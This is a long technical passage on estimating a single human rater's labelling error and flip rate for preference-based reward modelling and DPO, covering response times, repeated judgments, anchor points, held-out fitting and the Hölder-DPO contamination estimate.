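With the same error in t and a first estimate of 1.5, the result is now 1.9. The remaining error is roughly the product of the two original errors, so it is small when both are fairly small.

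In one simulation by Sawarni and colleagues, with 2,000 comparisons and a barrier of 1.1, the mean squared error of the learned rewards was 17.1 from choices alone, 11.8 with the simple loss and 9.5 with the corrected one. Decisions improved less. The reward lost through wrong picks on new pairs fell from 0.37 to 0.32 with the simple loss and to 0.30 with the corrected one. All the response times, including those in an experiment on pairs of images, were generated by the same diffusion model that justifies the loss, so these results don't show that the method works on people. Sawarni and colleagues also sketch a version for DPO that takes its first estimate from an ordinary DPO run, but they leave its development to future work.

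Kaufmann and colleagues make a weaker assumption. Their method uses only the order of the response times, so it needs faster choices to reflect stronger preferences but doesn't need an exact formula linking speed to strength. It also compares times only within groups where they should be comparable, such as choices by one annotator or in one session. In simulations, it matched the performance of plain Bradley-Terry training with 61% to 83% of the data.

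There is also some evidence from real response times. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) used data from 42 people choosing between pairs of foods. Given 16 examples, the model predicted the choices of people it hadn't seen in training with 63.1% accuracy, which rose to 70.5% when the examples included response times. The gain is useful, but people can take in a picture or the name of a food almost at once, so most of the recorded time was probably decision time.

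### Why long answers hide the decision

The invented rater spends most of her recorded time reading the texts she compares. In the table above, moving from a toss-up to a strong preference (a reward difference of 4) saves her about four seconds. At 233 milliseconds per word, she can read about 18 words in that time. If one pair of answers is 100 words longer than another, reading it takes 23 seconds longer, several times that saving.

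Subtracting an estimate of her reading time would help only if the estimate were accurate to within a second or two. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* found in simulations based on real choices that ignoring non-decision time did little harm, but it assumed this time was the same for every pair. Sawarni and colleagues acknowledge that non-decision time may depend on the text in language tasks. Their correction protects against small errors in the estimate, but an error of 20 seconds is large compared with a decision that takes eight seconds.

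In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, people often skipped the ends of answers, especially ones they rejected, which suggests that they also start deciding before they finish reading. They reread something in 54% of trials, usually the answer they ended up choosing, perhaps to confirm their choice. A strong preference might therefore shorten the reading, because she gives up on a bad answer early, or lengthen it, because she rereads the good one. Pairs of annotators who disagreed did read more slowly than pairs who agreed (338 milliseconds per word, against 315), so reading speed may help identify close calls. But those are averages over hundreds of people, and the difference is only about 7%.

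In the most direct test on text, Kaufmann and colleagues applied their method to the response times in MultiPref, and the RewardBench 2 score fell from 52.6% to 47.2%, about the same as with random rankings (47.7%). For a typical annotator, response time had a correlation of 0.47 with text length but only −0.08 with agreement among annotators, which the researchers used as a stand-in for preference strength. When they compared only texts of similar length, the correlation with agreement weakened to −0.05. The MultiPref annotators also had to rate strength and justify their choices while being timed, and Kaufmann and colleagues think a simpler task might give better results.

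The invented rater can avoid that last problem by logging her click on an answer before the strength question appears. She could also press a key when she finishes reading to get a rough decision time, though this would miss any decision she made while reading. Even so, with 310 pairs, a correlation of 0.08 is less than one and a half standard errors from zero, so she probably couldn't tell from her own log whether the times were informative. Her own rating is a better guide to how strong a preference was.

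## Estimating the error rate from pairs judged twice

Over her eight sittings, the invented rater judged 50 pairs twice within the same sitting. She picked the same answer both times on 41 pairs and reversed her choice on the other nine, so her reversal rate is 18%. Her error rate should be lower than that, because one bad judgment out of two is enough to produce a reversal. We can work out how much lower with the true-and-error model from the psychology of decision-making.

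Birnbaum (2013), in *True-and-error models violate independence and yet they are testable*, traces the true-and-error model to a 1971 paper by Lichtenstein and Slovic. Lichtenstein and Slovic had people evaluate gambles in two ways and needed to know whether the contradictions were real or random error. Birnbaum (2021), in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, derives the version for a pair that someone judges twice in one sitting.

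### From reversals to an error rate

Suppose the rater prefers one of two answers and keeps that preference throughout the sitting. Each time she judges the pair, she has a chance e of mistakenly recording the opposite choice. Errors are independent, so a mistake at the first showing doesn't change the chance of one at the second. Assume also that e is below 0.5, so that she usually records the answer she prefers.

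Write q for the probability that she truly prefers the first answer. Her two judgments can come out in four ways:

| Her two choices | Probability | With e = 0.1 and q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| First, first | q(1 − e)² + (1 − q)e² | 0.41 |
| First, second | e(1 − e) | 0.09 |
| Second, first | e(1 − e) | 0.09 |
| Second, second | qe² + (1 − q)(1 − e)² | 0.41 |

There are two routes to "first, second". Either she prefers the first answer and slips at the second showing, with probability q(1 − e)e, or she prefers the second answer and slips at the first showing, with probability (1 − q)e(1 − e). These add up to e(1 − e), because q and 1 − q sum to 1. The opposite reversal works out the same way. So it makes no difference how often she prefers the first answer, and

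reversal rate = 2e(1 − e).

Solving for e gives

e = (1 − sqrt(1 − 2 × reversal rate)) / 2.

A reversal rate of 0.18 gives a retest error rate, e, of 0.10. When errors are rare, e is roughly half the reversal rate. Someone who tossed a coin for every choice would reverse herself half the time, which gives e = 0.5.

If the model holds, repeats also help estimate how likely an individual label is to be right. With e at 0.1, she is right both times on 81% of pairs and wrong both times on 1%. When she makes the same choice twice, it is therefore right about 99% of the time, compared with 90% when she judges a pair only once. A reversed pair has one right label and one wrong one, but the two choices alone don't show which is right.

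The model makes one prediction she can check, that the two kinds of reversal should be equally common. Because the answers swap sides, she can check it by comparing left-left and right-right reversals, as she planned. With only nine reversals, the test is weak. A split of seven to two could easily be chance, and only eight to one or nine to zero would be surprising.

Birnbaum applies the model to one pair that a person judges twice in each of many sittings, so each pair can have its own error rate. The invented rater has 50 different pairs, each judged twice in the same sitting, so she can estimate only one rate for all of them. Her error rate may also change as she practises or tires, and the formula then gives roughly the average. If she made errors on 5% of first showings and 15% of second showings, her reversal rate would be 18.5%, and the formula would give e = 0.10.

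### Why later repeats don't belong in the calculation

The formula treats every reversal within a session as an error. Birnbaum and Wan (2020), in *MARTER*, describe this as a simplifying assumption, and they distinguish "replications" within a session from "repetitions" across sessions. A person who returns on another day may have changed her mind, and the formula would count that change as an error. In Birnbaum's 2021 experiment with gambles, people reversed 13.5% of their choices within sessions and 18.1% between them. Those rates would give error rates of 0.07 and 0.10 for the same people and choices. The invented rater therefore leaves her 40 later repeats out of the calculation.

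Preferences can also shift within a sitting. Birnbaum and Quan (2020) simulated this in *Note on Birnbaum and Wan (2020)* and found that the model counted these changes as errors. With a true error rate of 0.10, the estimates in the online *Supplement to Birnbaum and Quan (2020)* ranged from 0.11 to 0.19 when preferences drifted gradually, and from 0.26 to 0.30 when the simulated person drew new preferences at random before each showing. The standard test of fit detected the problem every time, but each simulation had 10,000 sessions, and a rater with 50 pairs would probably not notice it.

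People sometimes reverse themselves on purpose. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, had participants choose between lotteries. In one part of the experiment, they asked each question three times in a row and told participants beforehand that they would. 71% of participants gave different answers to the same question at least once. Almost all of them acknowledged this in a questionnaire afterwards, and 79% said it was deliberate, typically to hedge or diversify.

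Hedging made some sense there because the experiment paid out on one randomly chosen round. The invented rater gains nothing from spreading her choices over two answers about mortgages, and she can't plan to when the repeats are blind. But 90% of the participants also changed their answers when the repeats were far apart and unannounced, and those who did tended to be the ones who switched in the other part. A later overview, *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2022), treats deliberate mixing as one cause of inconsistent choice, alongside changing preferences and mistakes. It seems a stretch to call all of this inconsistency error, since some of it is what people do when they aren't sure which option they want.

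### How precise the estimate is

The estimate of e is imprecise because it rests on only nine reversals in 50 pairs. The standard error of the reversal rate is sqrt(0.18 × 0.82 / 50), or 0.054. Near e = 0.1, a small change in e changes the reversal rate by 2(1 − 2e) = 1.6 times as much, so the standard error of e is 0.054 / 1.6, or 0.034.

The table shows what more repeats would buy if the reversal rate stayed at 18%.

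| Pairs judged twice | Reversals | Standard error of e | 95% confidence interval for e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9 | 0.034 | 0.05 to 0.19 |
| 100 | 18 | 0.024 | 0.06 to 0.16 |
| 200 | 36 | 0.017 | 0.07 to 0.14 |

With 50 repeats, the number of errors among her 400 labels could be from about 20 to about 76. Halving the standard error takes four times as many repeats, and judging 200 pairs twice would use all 400 judgments. That doesn't seem worthwhile, because she would lose more than a third of her 310 distinct pairs and still not know whether her error rate was 0.07 or 0.14.

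Birnbaum and Wan distinguish a group version of the model, in which many people each complete at least one session, from an individual version, in which one person completes many. The individual version fits the rater's situation better, but to use it in full, she would have to judge each test pair twice in every sitting. Over eight sittings, that makes 16 judgments per pair, so her whole budget would cover only 25 pairs.

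When data are this thin, a Bayesian estimate is a sensible alternative. It combines the reversals with a prior, which describes how plausible each error rate seemed beforehand. Low error rates are more plausible than rates near 50%, so the prior could be highest at e = 0 and fall linearly to zero at e = 0.5. This is the same as treating every reversal rate between 0 and 50% as equally likely.

With this prior, nine reversals in 50 give an average estimate of 0.11, close to the formula's 0.10. The prior matters more in small groups of pairs. If she had repeated only 22 pairs and reversed none, the formula would estimate her error rate as zero, which is implausible, while the Bayesian estimate would be 0.02. According to Birnbaum, Bayesian and conventional analyses of true-and-error models have mostly led to the same conclusions so far.

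### Why the retest error rate is not the flip rate

The disagreement rate between repeated judgments can't distinguish misclicks from close calls, so 0.10 may not be the right epsilon for a DPO loss that allows for flips. If her preferences were completely fixed and she clicked the wrong side 10% of the time, two independent judgments of a pair would disagree 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time. They would disagree just as often if she never misclicked but picked her usual answer with probability 0.9 on every pair.

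Part of the trouble is that "error" covers more in Birnbaum's model than "flip" does in the flip model. He counts random variation in how a person evaluates and compares the options as error, together with misreading and wrong clicks. Bradley-Terry assigns the variation in evaluation to the choice probability p, which leaves only the slips for epsilon. When both are present, and p is the probability of her usual choice on a pair, the retest error rate for that pair is

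e = epsilon + (1 − 2 epsilon)(1 − p).

The second term comes from close calls. An e of 0.10 could result from a flip rate of 0.10 with p = 1, a flip rate of 0.05 with p = 0.94, or no flips with p = 0.90. Since the second term is never negative, the rater's flip rate is at most e, apart from sampling error, provided that her flips are independent and she doesn't remember her earlier choices.

Repeating a pair more often wouldn't show whether a person's reversals are mistakes or random choices, as a hypothetical table in Birnbaum's 2013 paper illustrates. A person judges one pair twice in each of 100 blocks of trials, and picks B both times in 36 blocks, A both times in 16, and one of each in 48. These counts fit someone who always prefers B but picks A by mistake 40% of the time. They fit equally well if each choice is an independent random draw with a 60% chance of B. Checking for equal numbers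 of each kind of reversal can't distinguish the two explanations either.

The distinction matters for training because the Bradley-Terry part of the loss already accounts for split labels on close pairs. If most of the rater's reversals were close calls and she set epsilon to 0.10, the loss would account for the same inconsistency twice.

### What clear pairs reveal about flips

Flips are easiest to notice on easy pairs, including when pairs are judged twice. The table shows the reversal rates that the flip model predicts for two independent judgments.

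| Reward difference | Reversals with no flips | Reversals with a flip rate of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 39% | 43% |
| 2 | 21% | 31% |
| 4 | 3.5% | 20% |
| 6 | 0.5% | 18% |

At a reward difference of 1, the rater would need hundreds of repeats to tell 39% from 43%. At a difference of 4, the two rates are far enough apart that a couple of dozen pairs can be informative, so the strength ratings from her plan are useful.

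She rated 22 of the 50 pairs as clear and 28 as close, meaning she had at most a slight preference. She reversed her choice on one clear pair and eight close ones. The formula gives a retest error rate of 0.02 for the clear pairs and 0.17 for the close ones. She should group the pairs by her rating at the first showing. If she counted a pair as clear only when she had rated it clear both times, she would exclude pairs that she first rated clear but then reversed and rated close, and the clear group would look too reliable.

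Both estimates are rough. The 95% confidence interval runs from nearly zero to 0.12 for clear pairs and from 0.08 to 0.38 for close ones. If strength made no difference, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 6% of the time. The difference is in the expected direction, though, and *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* also found that strong preferences were more consistent in its three-day retest.

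With a flip rate of 0.1, at least 18% of the clear pairs should have reversed, or about four of the 22, and the chance of one or none would have been about 7%. With no flips and a reward difference of 4, she would expect 0.8 reversals, close to the one she got. A reward difference of about 1.6 would also explain the eight reversals in the 28 close pairs without any flips. Her flip rate is probably nearer to 0.02 than to 0.10. The Bayesian estimate for the clear pairs is 0.04, which may be safer to use because those pairs had only one reversal.

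The lottery experiment supports looking at clear pairs. Agranov and Ortoleva found that people changed their answers almost only on "hard" questions, in which neither lottery was clearly better. Misreading a lottery or pressing the wrong key would have caused reversals on the other questions too, so these mistakes were rare. The rater has far more text to misread, so her flip rate on clear pairs could well be higher than theirs.

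The difference in reward between two options doesn't always predict how clear the choice is. Agranov and Ortoleva report that differences in expected utility, a standard measure of how much a lottery is worth to someone, poorly predicted which questions people found hard. Birnbaum describes a well-known counterexample to the idea that choice probabilities depend only on differences in value. Someone torn between a trip to Paris and a trip to Rome will always take Rome plus one dollar over Rome alone, but the extra dollar doesn't settle the choice between Rome and Paris.

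Suppose a rater is torn between a worked example and a general explanation of mortgages. If someone fixes a typo in the worked example, she will always pick the corrected version over the original, but she may still be torn between the corrected version and the explanation. Bradley-Terry can't reproduce this, because if the correction raises the reward enough to decide the first comparison, it must also decide the second. The original and corrected versions are still a good pair to repeat when looking for errors, because a reversal would almost certainly be a slip, even though she hardly cares about the typo.

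An error rate estimated from clear pairs, like one estimated from the obvious pairs in her plan, may understate how often she misreads close pairs. If she uses 0.02 or 0.04 for all her labels, she assumes that her error rates on clear and close pairs differ only slightly.

### Errors that repeats miss

If she recognises a repeated pair and copies her earlier choice from memory, she also copies any slip in it, so the slip doesn't show up as a reversal and the estimated error rate is too low. Schwarz, Revilla and Weber (2020), in *Memory Effects in Repeated Survey Questions*, asked people to reproduce an answer they had given about 20 minutes earlier in the same survey. They found that 60% could, and estimated that 17% did so because they remembered the answer.

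If the rater remembered her choice on 17% of her repeated pairs, her nine reversals would all come from the other 83%. Her reversal rate on those pairs would be about 22%, and her estimated error rate, e, would rise from 0.10 to 0.12. That correction is small compared with the uncertainty from having only 50 pairs. But it may be larger for clear pairs, which she relies on to estimate flips, if strong preferences are easier to remember.

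Waiting longer within a sitting might not help much. Schwarz and colleagues saw no decline in memory as the interval grew, and a task designed to interfere with memory made no difference either. The rater's plan puts at least 20 other judgments between the two showings, which takes about 40 minutes at nearly two minutes each. Unlike a survey respondent, she has to remember which of two long texts she liked, and the texts have changed places, so she can't just repeat a remembered click.

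Like a wrong criterion, a mistake she makes every time never shows up in a retest. Birnbaum's 2021 experiment included checks in which one gamble paid at least as much as the other whichever marble was drawn from the urn, and more for some marbles. In one check, for example, the better gamble paid $10, $9 or $8 depending on the colour, and the other paid $8 for every colour. Two participants agreed with themselves on 99% of their repeated choices, and both picked the worse gamble in all 60 checks. Birnbaum suggests that they always chose the gamble with the narrower range of prizes, without noticing when it was worse. Their reversals would give an error rate of about 0.005.

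The invented rater could do the same if she had a false belief about one of her topics. If she thought a soft yolk took twelve minutes, she would pick the twelve-minute answer every time and probably rate it a clear preference. A mistake like this can be detected only on a pair whose right answer is known independently, and most questions of taste have no such answer.

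## Estimating the error rate when each pair was judged once

Most preference datasets contain no planned repeats. If the invented rater had labeled each of her 310 pairs only once, she would have no reversals to count and would have to estimate her flip rate from how consistent her labels on different pairs were with one another.

### Why single labels leave the flip rate open

With one judgment per pair, we can estimate only the recorded choice probability, epsilon + (1 − 2 epsilon) p, and many combinations of the error rate epsilon and the error-free choice probability p give the same value. If a person marks the more detailed answer as better on 80% of a large group of similar pairs, she may make no errors (p = 0.80), or she may always prefer the more detailed answer (p = 1) and mislabel 20% of the pairs.

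Comparing the recorded probabilities of different kinds of pairs isn't enough to determine the error rate. Hanada and Futami (2026) prove this in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* for one annotator who labels each item once, with error rates that don't depend on a known score for the item. If the recorded probabilities stay at least some fixed distance from 0 and 1, infinitely many combinations of error rates and true probabilities produce exactly the same data, however many labels there are. You can construct one by choosing a flip rate that is no higher than either the lowest recorded probability or 1 minus the highest, then solving for the true probability p.

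In the paper's example, the score z is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the recorded probability is 0.35 + 0.3z. The middle two rows of this table come from the paper, and the others follow from the same algebra.

| Flip rate | Choice probability p | Recorded probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 + 0.3z | 0.35 + 0.3z |
| 0.10 | 0.3125 + 0.375z | 0.35 + 0.3z |
| 0.20 | 0.25 + 0.5z | 0.35 + 0.3z |
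| 0.35 | z | 0.35 + 0.3z |

If z is a model's prediction of her choice, the labels are equally consistent with a badly calibrated model and a rater who makes no errors (first row), or with a perfect model and a rater who flips 35% of her labels (last row).

Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2023), in *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning*, show that settling such questions without further assumptions takes at least 2C − 1 labels per item, where C is the number of possible classes. A choice between two answers therefore needs at least three labels. This is plausible because there are three unknowns: how often the first answer is truly the preferred one, how often the rater gets it wrong when it is, and how often she gets it wrong when it isn't. Three labels per pair give three frequencies from which to estimate these unknowns, while one label gives only one. Two judgments were enough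 for the retest error rate because Birnbaum's model uses the same error rate for both answers, which removes an unknown.

Even three labels per pair help only if she has one settled choice for each pair, because repeated labels can't distinguish mistaken choices from close calls. Nguyen and colleagues avoid collecting extra labels by using the labels of similar items. That is reasonable for a large collection of photographs, but the 310 pairs here cover some 250 different prompts, so each pair has few similar ones.

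### The limit set by the most predictable pairs

Single labels do rule out high flip rates, because a rater who flips 20% of her labels at random can't be 93% predictable. Suppose a model predicts her choices on a group of pairs, and let g be the average probability that she would pick the predicted answer without a slip. Then

share of labels predicted correctly = epsilon + (1 − 2 epsilon) g.

Since g is at most 1 and epsilon is below 0.5, this share is at most 1 − epsilon. So

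epsilon ≤ 1 − share predicted correctly.

If the model correctly predicts 93% of the labels in a group, the flip rate there is at most 7%. A poor model still gives a correct but loose limit. With 70% accuracy over all 310 pairs, she could conclude only that the flip rate is at most 30%. She should therefore look at the pairs that are easiest to predict.

To do this, the invented rater divides her pairs into five parts, trains on four and predicts the fifth. She repeats this for each part, so that every pair has a prediction from a model that wasn't trained on its label. She then takes the 60 pairs with the most confident predictions, and 56 of those predictions (93%) match her labels. She must choose the 60 by the model's confidence alone, because choosing them after checking which predictions were right would make the limit too low.

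With only 60 pairs, chance could easily have helped the model. Four misses in 60 are compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 15% at 95% confidence, so 15% is the limit she can rely on. That limit applies only to pairs like these 60, and she may misread close pairs more often.

### Pairs whose answer is certain

The limit becomes an estimate if p is 1 on some of the pairs. Researchers who study noisy labels call these pairs anchor points. Any label on them that goes against the certain answer must be a flip, so the share of such labels equals the flip rate.

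Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues (2016) analyze this kind of assumption in *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise*. They assume that most labels are correct, meaning that the two error proportions add up to less than 1, and that neither class's distribution can be written as a mixture that includes the other's. Exactly one solution then meets these assumptions, and it has the most label noise of all the solutions that fit the data. Assuming that the person is certain about some pairs therefore means attributing as much of the inconsistency to slips as the data allow.

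The anchor method overestimates the flip rate if no pair is quite certain. Suppose the rater's flip rate is 0.03 and her clearest pairs have p = 0.97. She will record the expected answer on 94.2% of them, so the estimate will be 0.058, nearly twice the true rate.

The usual method finds the item that a model is most confident about and takes the error rate from the model's probability for that item, so one bad probability can ruin the estimate. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (de Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues, 2026) uses a group of items instead. It trains a scoring function on half the labels, accepts at least a minimum number of the highest-scoring items in the other half, and counts how many of the accepted labels disagree. A smaller group is purer but gives a noisier count. The method also chooses the cut-off that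 makes the labels agree best, which probably lowers the estimate when there are few labels.

They prove a bound on the error of this estimate, but it would be no use to the invented rater. Its sampling term is sqrt(2 log(2/delta) / m) for m accepted items, where delta is the chance that the bound fails. With 60 items and delta at 0.05, this term alone is 0.35. Reducing it to 0.05 would take about 3,000 accepted items. The bound is a worst case. The ordinary standard error with 60 items is about 0.03, but it doesn't include the bias from pairs that weren't certain.

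She can also use the 20 obvious pairs in her labelling plan as hand-picked anchor points, which don't depend on a model. If she gets one of the 20 wrong, the estimated error rate is 0.05, with a 95% confidence interval from nearly zero to 0.25.

### Lapse rates and the shape of the choice curve

Psychophysicists, who study how physical stimuli relate to perception, have long estimated error rates for one observer at a time. In a typical experiment, the observer judges which of two lights is brighter. As the difference in brightness grows, the share of correct answers rises along an S-shaped curve but levels off a little below 100%, because the observer sometimes blinks or presses the wrong key. Researchers fit this shortfall as a "lapse rate". Because they assume the form of the curve, they can estimate the lapse rate without needing any single trial where the observer is certain to see the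 difference.

The same idea would work for a rater if Bradley-Terry were correct and we knew the reward differences. The experimenter sets the brightness of the lights, but we have to estimate reward differences from the same labels that contain the flips. A model can then fit many flips by shrinking all the differences, as this comparison shows.

| Reward difference | Recorded probability with a flip rate of 0.05 | Without flips, differences shrunk by 15% |
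|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| 6 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The columns are nearly the same up to a difference of 2. Among 50 pairs with a difference of 6, the flip model predicts between two and three labels for the worse answer, while the model without flips predicts 0.3. So even with known differences, the estimate would depend on a few labels for the worse answer in pairs with a large difference. A choice curve that approaches 1 more slowly than the logistic function could also produce those labels without any flips.

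Developers have often assumed a rate. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues trained agents on people's choices between short video clips. They assumed a 10% chance that the person responds uniformly at random, reasoning that people sometimes make errors even when one clip is much better. This amounts to a flip rate of 0.05. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that rates of 0.05 to 0.2 cover most real annotation noise. That range is too wide to give a useful estimate for one rater, since it allows anywhere from about 16 to 62 wrong labels out of 310.

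### Using a model's predictions in place of the truth

A third approach is to treat a model's predictions as the right answers and count how often the rater disagrees. *Learning from Noisy Singly-Labeled Data* (Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, 2017) describes a way to do this for crowdworkers. They trained a classifier on everyone's labels, estimated each worker's error rates from disagreements with the classifier, retrained it with those rates in the loss, and repeated. The older method of comparing workers directly would have rated every worker perfect, because each image had only one label. The new method could tell careful workers from random clickers if each worker labelled enough images.

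The method worked partly because a careless worker's labels were a small share of the training data, and other people's labels could correct the classifier. A classifier trained on one person's labels has no such correction, so it learns her systematic mistakes as if they were right. The method also assumes that each item has one true label that the model can learn, so close calls would count as errors. However, Khetan and colleagues find that when workers are good enough and the budget is fixed, labeling more items once each trains a better classifier than labeling fewer items several times.

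### Fitting the flip rate on held-out comparisons

A recent estimator handles close calls better, because it fits the flip model's full probabilities. Okabe, Kishida and colleagues (2026), in *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery*, asked experts which of two crystals had the flatter electronic band, a feature visible in a plot of the crystal's electron energies. The training set had 3,504 votes on 2,953 comparisons, most of them judged once. The estimate takes four steps:

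1. Divide the comparisons into five parts and train a reward model on four of them, together with a provisional flip rate. The reward model fits these comparisons almost perfectly, which makes slips look rarer than they are, so the researchers discard this flip rate.
2. Freeze the reward model and compute the reward difference for every comparison in the fifth part.
3. On those held-out comparisons, fit a scale and a new flip rate, using epsilon + (1 − 2 epsilon) sigma(scale × difference) as the probability that the first crystal is recorded as preferred.
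4. Calculate how plausible each flip rate is, allowing for uncertainty in the scale, and report the average with a 95% interval.

The scale of the reward differences matters because an overfitted reward model is usually overconfident. If it gives one response in a held-out pair a 99.9% probability of being chosen and the expert chose the other, a flip looks like the only explanation. Shrinking the reward differences can move that probability close enough to 50% that the expert's choice is plausible without a flip.

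For the experts, the estimate was 0.050, with an interval from 0.008 to 0.092. To test the method, Okabe and colleagues took 2,714 comparisons labelled by a computed flatness score and reversed a known share of the labels at random. They also tried a cruder margin. A standard version of DPO for image-like generators uses this margin because those generators can't easily compute the probability of their finished output.

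| Labels reversed | Estimated flip rate | Estimate with the cruder margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.016 | 0.211 |
| 5% | 0.035 | 0.250 |
| 10% | 0.095 | 0.311 |
| 20% | 0.278 | 0.383 |

The main estimates are good for true error rates up to 10% and clearly too high at 20%, though the 95% interval still contained the true rate. These tests are easier than the real task in one respect, because a formula chose the original labels and would always have given the same pair the same label, whereas an expert might not.

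If the interval's width shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, 310 labels would give an interval more than three times as wide as the experts'. Around an estimate of 0.05, it would run from zero to about 0.19. The reward model would also be trained on less than a tenth as much data, and the published interval doesn't include uncertainty about the reward model.

With so few labels, the result also depends heavily on the prior. Okabe and colleagues used one that has a mean of 0.10 and gives low flip rates more weight. If the invented rater used the same prior and got an estimate of 0.10, most of that estimate might have come from the prior. Rerunning the calculation with a different prior would show her how far the estimate moves.

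When experts' votes are pooled, someone with an unusual taste can look like someone who makes mistakes. This can't happen with a single rater, though a change in her taste between sittings could still look like mistakes.

### The contamination estimate of Hölder-DPO

*Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) estimates the share of wrong labels from a single training run, with no held-out data. Its method, Hölder-DPO, changes the loss so that a label has almost no influence once the model assigns it a very low probability. After training, flipped labels should therefore stand out by their low probability.

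Write s for the probability, sigma(margin), that the trained model gives to a recorded label. The number gamma controls how strongly the loss ignores improbable labels, and the default is 2. With a little algebra, their formula becomes

estimate = 1 − (average of s) × (average of s^gamma) / (average of s^(1 + gamma)).

Suppose the model gives 90 of 100 labels a probability s of 0.95 and the other ten a probability of 0.05. The averages of s, s² and s³ are 0.860, 0.813 and 0.772. The estimated error rate is then 1 − 0.860 × 0.813 / 0.772, or about 0.09, which is close to the 10% of labels that look wrong.

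The formula assumes that correct labels get high probabilities and flipped ones get probabilities near zero, which isn't true of close calls. Suppose there are 200 pairs with no flipped labels, 100 with p = 0.6 and 100 with p = 0.95, and the model's probabilities are exactly right. On average, 60 labels get s = 0.6, 40 get 0.4, 95 get 0.95 and five get 0.05. The formula then estimates an error rate of 0.16. It gives zero only when every label has the same probability, so it counts any spread between clear and close pairs as flips.

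It can also miss real flips. *Generalised Robust Bayes for Joint Inference of Model and Contamination* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Matsubara, 2026) shows that a closely related estimator falls below the true rate when wrong data overlap with correct data. If the model gives wrong data points, on average, a quarter of the weight it gives correct ones, a true rate of 0.10 is estimated as 0.075. The extreme case is a flip on a pair whose two labels are equally probable.

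The published tests of Hölder-DPO mostly avoided close choices. In one test, a sentiment classifier ranked film-review continuations, and the researchers removed pairs with nearly equal scores before flipping labels in a training set of 10,000 pairs. The estimated flip rate was accurate up to a true rate of 0.2 and then levelled off. At a true rate of 0.4, the default value of gamma gave an estimate of 0.24, while other values between 1 and 8 gave estimates from 0.25 to 0.44. Someone who didn't know the true rate couldn't have told which estimate to trust.

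The estimated error rate was about 0.25 for Anthropic's HH dataset, a widely used set of people's choices between assistant answers, without any added flips. Among the labels the method removed, the researchers found many for harmful requests where both answers supplied information. An annotator who thinks both answers should have refused has little basis for choosing, so I expect some of these labels to be close calls or non-attitudes rather than slips.

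For the invented rater, the result would also depend on when she stopped training. Before the first step, every margin is zero and every s is 0.5, so the formula gives zero. If the model memorised all 310 labels, every s would approach 1 and the formula would again give nearly zero. The loss is meant to prevent memorisation by ignoring improbable labels, but this works only after the model has learned enough from the other labels to give the wrong ones a low probability.

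### Choosing epsilon by cross-validation

Chowdhury and colleagues recommend cross-validation for robust DPO, which may avoid the need for these estimators, but the result depends on the score used to compare values of epsilon on held-out labels. Accuracy is a poor score because epsilon mainly changes the model's confidence, and much less often changes which answer it ranks higher. A better score is the flip-aware likelihood, the probability the model gives to the recorded labels after allowing for flips.

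Even this score is poor at distinguishing similar flip rates. Suppose her true rate is 0.05 and 136 of her 310 pairs, the same share she rated clear among her repeated pairs, are so clear that p is practically 1. If the model ranked all 136 correctly, she would expect about seven of her choices to disagree with it. About one time in seven, ten or more would disagree, and 0.10 would then score better than 0.05. She would need about 380 clear pairs for the expected difference in score to reach two standard errors, and more with a real model, which also ranks some clear pairs wrongly.

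Studies of robust methods often make this step easier than it would be for her. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tunes every method on a validation set with correct labels, which are available because the flips were simulated. The paper also shows that allowing for flips can make estimates less accurate when there are none. In that case, three methods that allow for flips had relative estimation errors between 0.250 and 0.722, compared with 0.162 for a fit to the true labels.

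### Why a poorly fitting model looks like a noisy rater

Every method that relies on a model has trouble separating the rater's slips from gaps in what the model has learned. Suppose a rater prefers short answers to factual questions and long answers to travel questions, but the model was trained mostly on factual questions and has learned only that she likes short answers. On 30 held-out travel pairs, it confidently predicts the short answer, and she picks the long one. If the model is confident and correct on the other 280 pairs, the best-fitting flip rate is about 0.10, although she made no slips. Rescaling the rewards hardly helps, because the model's confident predictions are correct on most pairs.

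In the crystal experiment, the cruder margin added 0.18 to 0.21 to the estimate at every true flip rate, which shows how large this effect can be. On the experts' own votes, it would have given an estimate of 0.200 instead of 0.050. A language model's margins can be computed exactly, so the rater would avoid that fault, but a model trained on 310 labels will have other faults.

Apart from sampling error, the upper limit from predictable pairs still holds despite this problem. Preferences the model hasn't learned can only lower the share of labels it predicts correctly, which makes the limit looser. But the limit is not an estimate of her error rate. If she enters 0.07 into the loss because the model missed 7% of her clearest pairs, she may be counting preferences the model hasn't learned as slips.

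One partial check is to repeat the held-out fit with models trained on 100, 175 and 250 labels. Her flip rate doesn't depend on the size of the training set, so if the estimate keeps falling as the set grows, part of it probably came from the model's errors in predicting her preferences. With so few labels, the trend may be hard to see.

She could also reverse some of her labels on purpose and check whether the estimate rises by the right amount, but this would miss the most important error, which is an estimate that is too high before any labels are reversed. With the cruder margin, the estimate was 0.211 on labels that the researchers knew contained no flips, and it rose by a reasonable-looking 0.17 when they reversed 20% of them. They could detect the error only because they knew the original labels were free of flips. She has no set of labels that she knows to be free of slips. The closest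 substitute is her 20 obvious pairs, where she decided on the right answer before she started.

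## Cyclic choices: finding them and what DPO does with them

A cycle needs at least three answers to one prompt, so the invented rater's 250 ordinary pairs can't reveal one. The compared pairs must also close a loop. If she judges only A over B and B over C, rewards of 2, 1 and 0 fit both labels, and she never finds out whether she would have picked C over A. If she also compares C with A and picks C, the three choices form a cycle called a circular triad.

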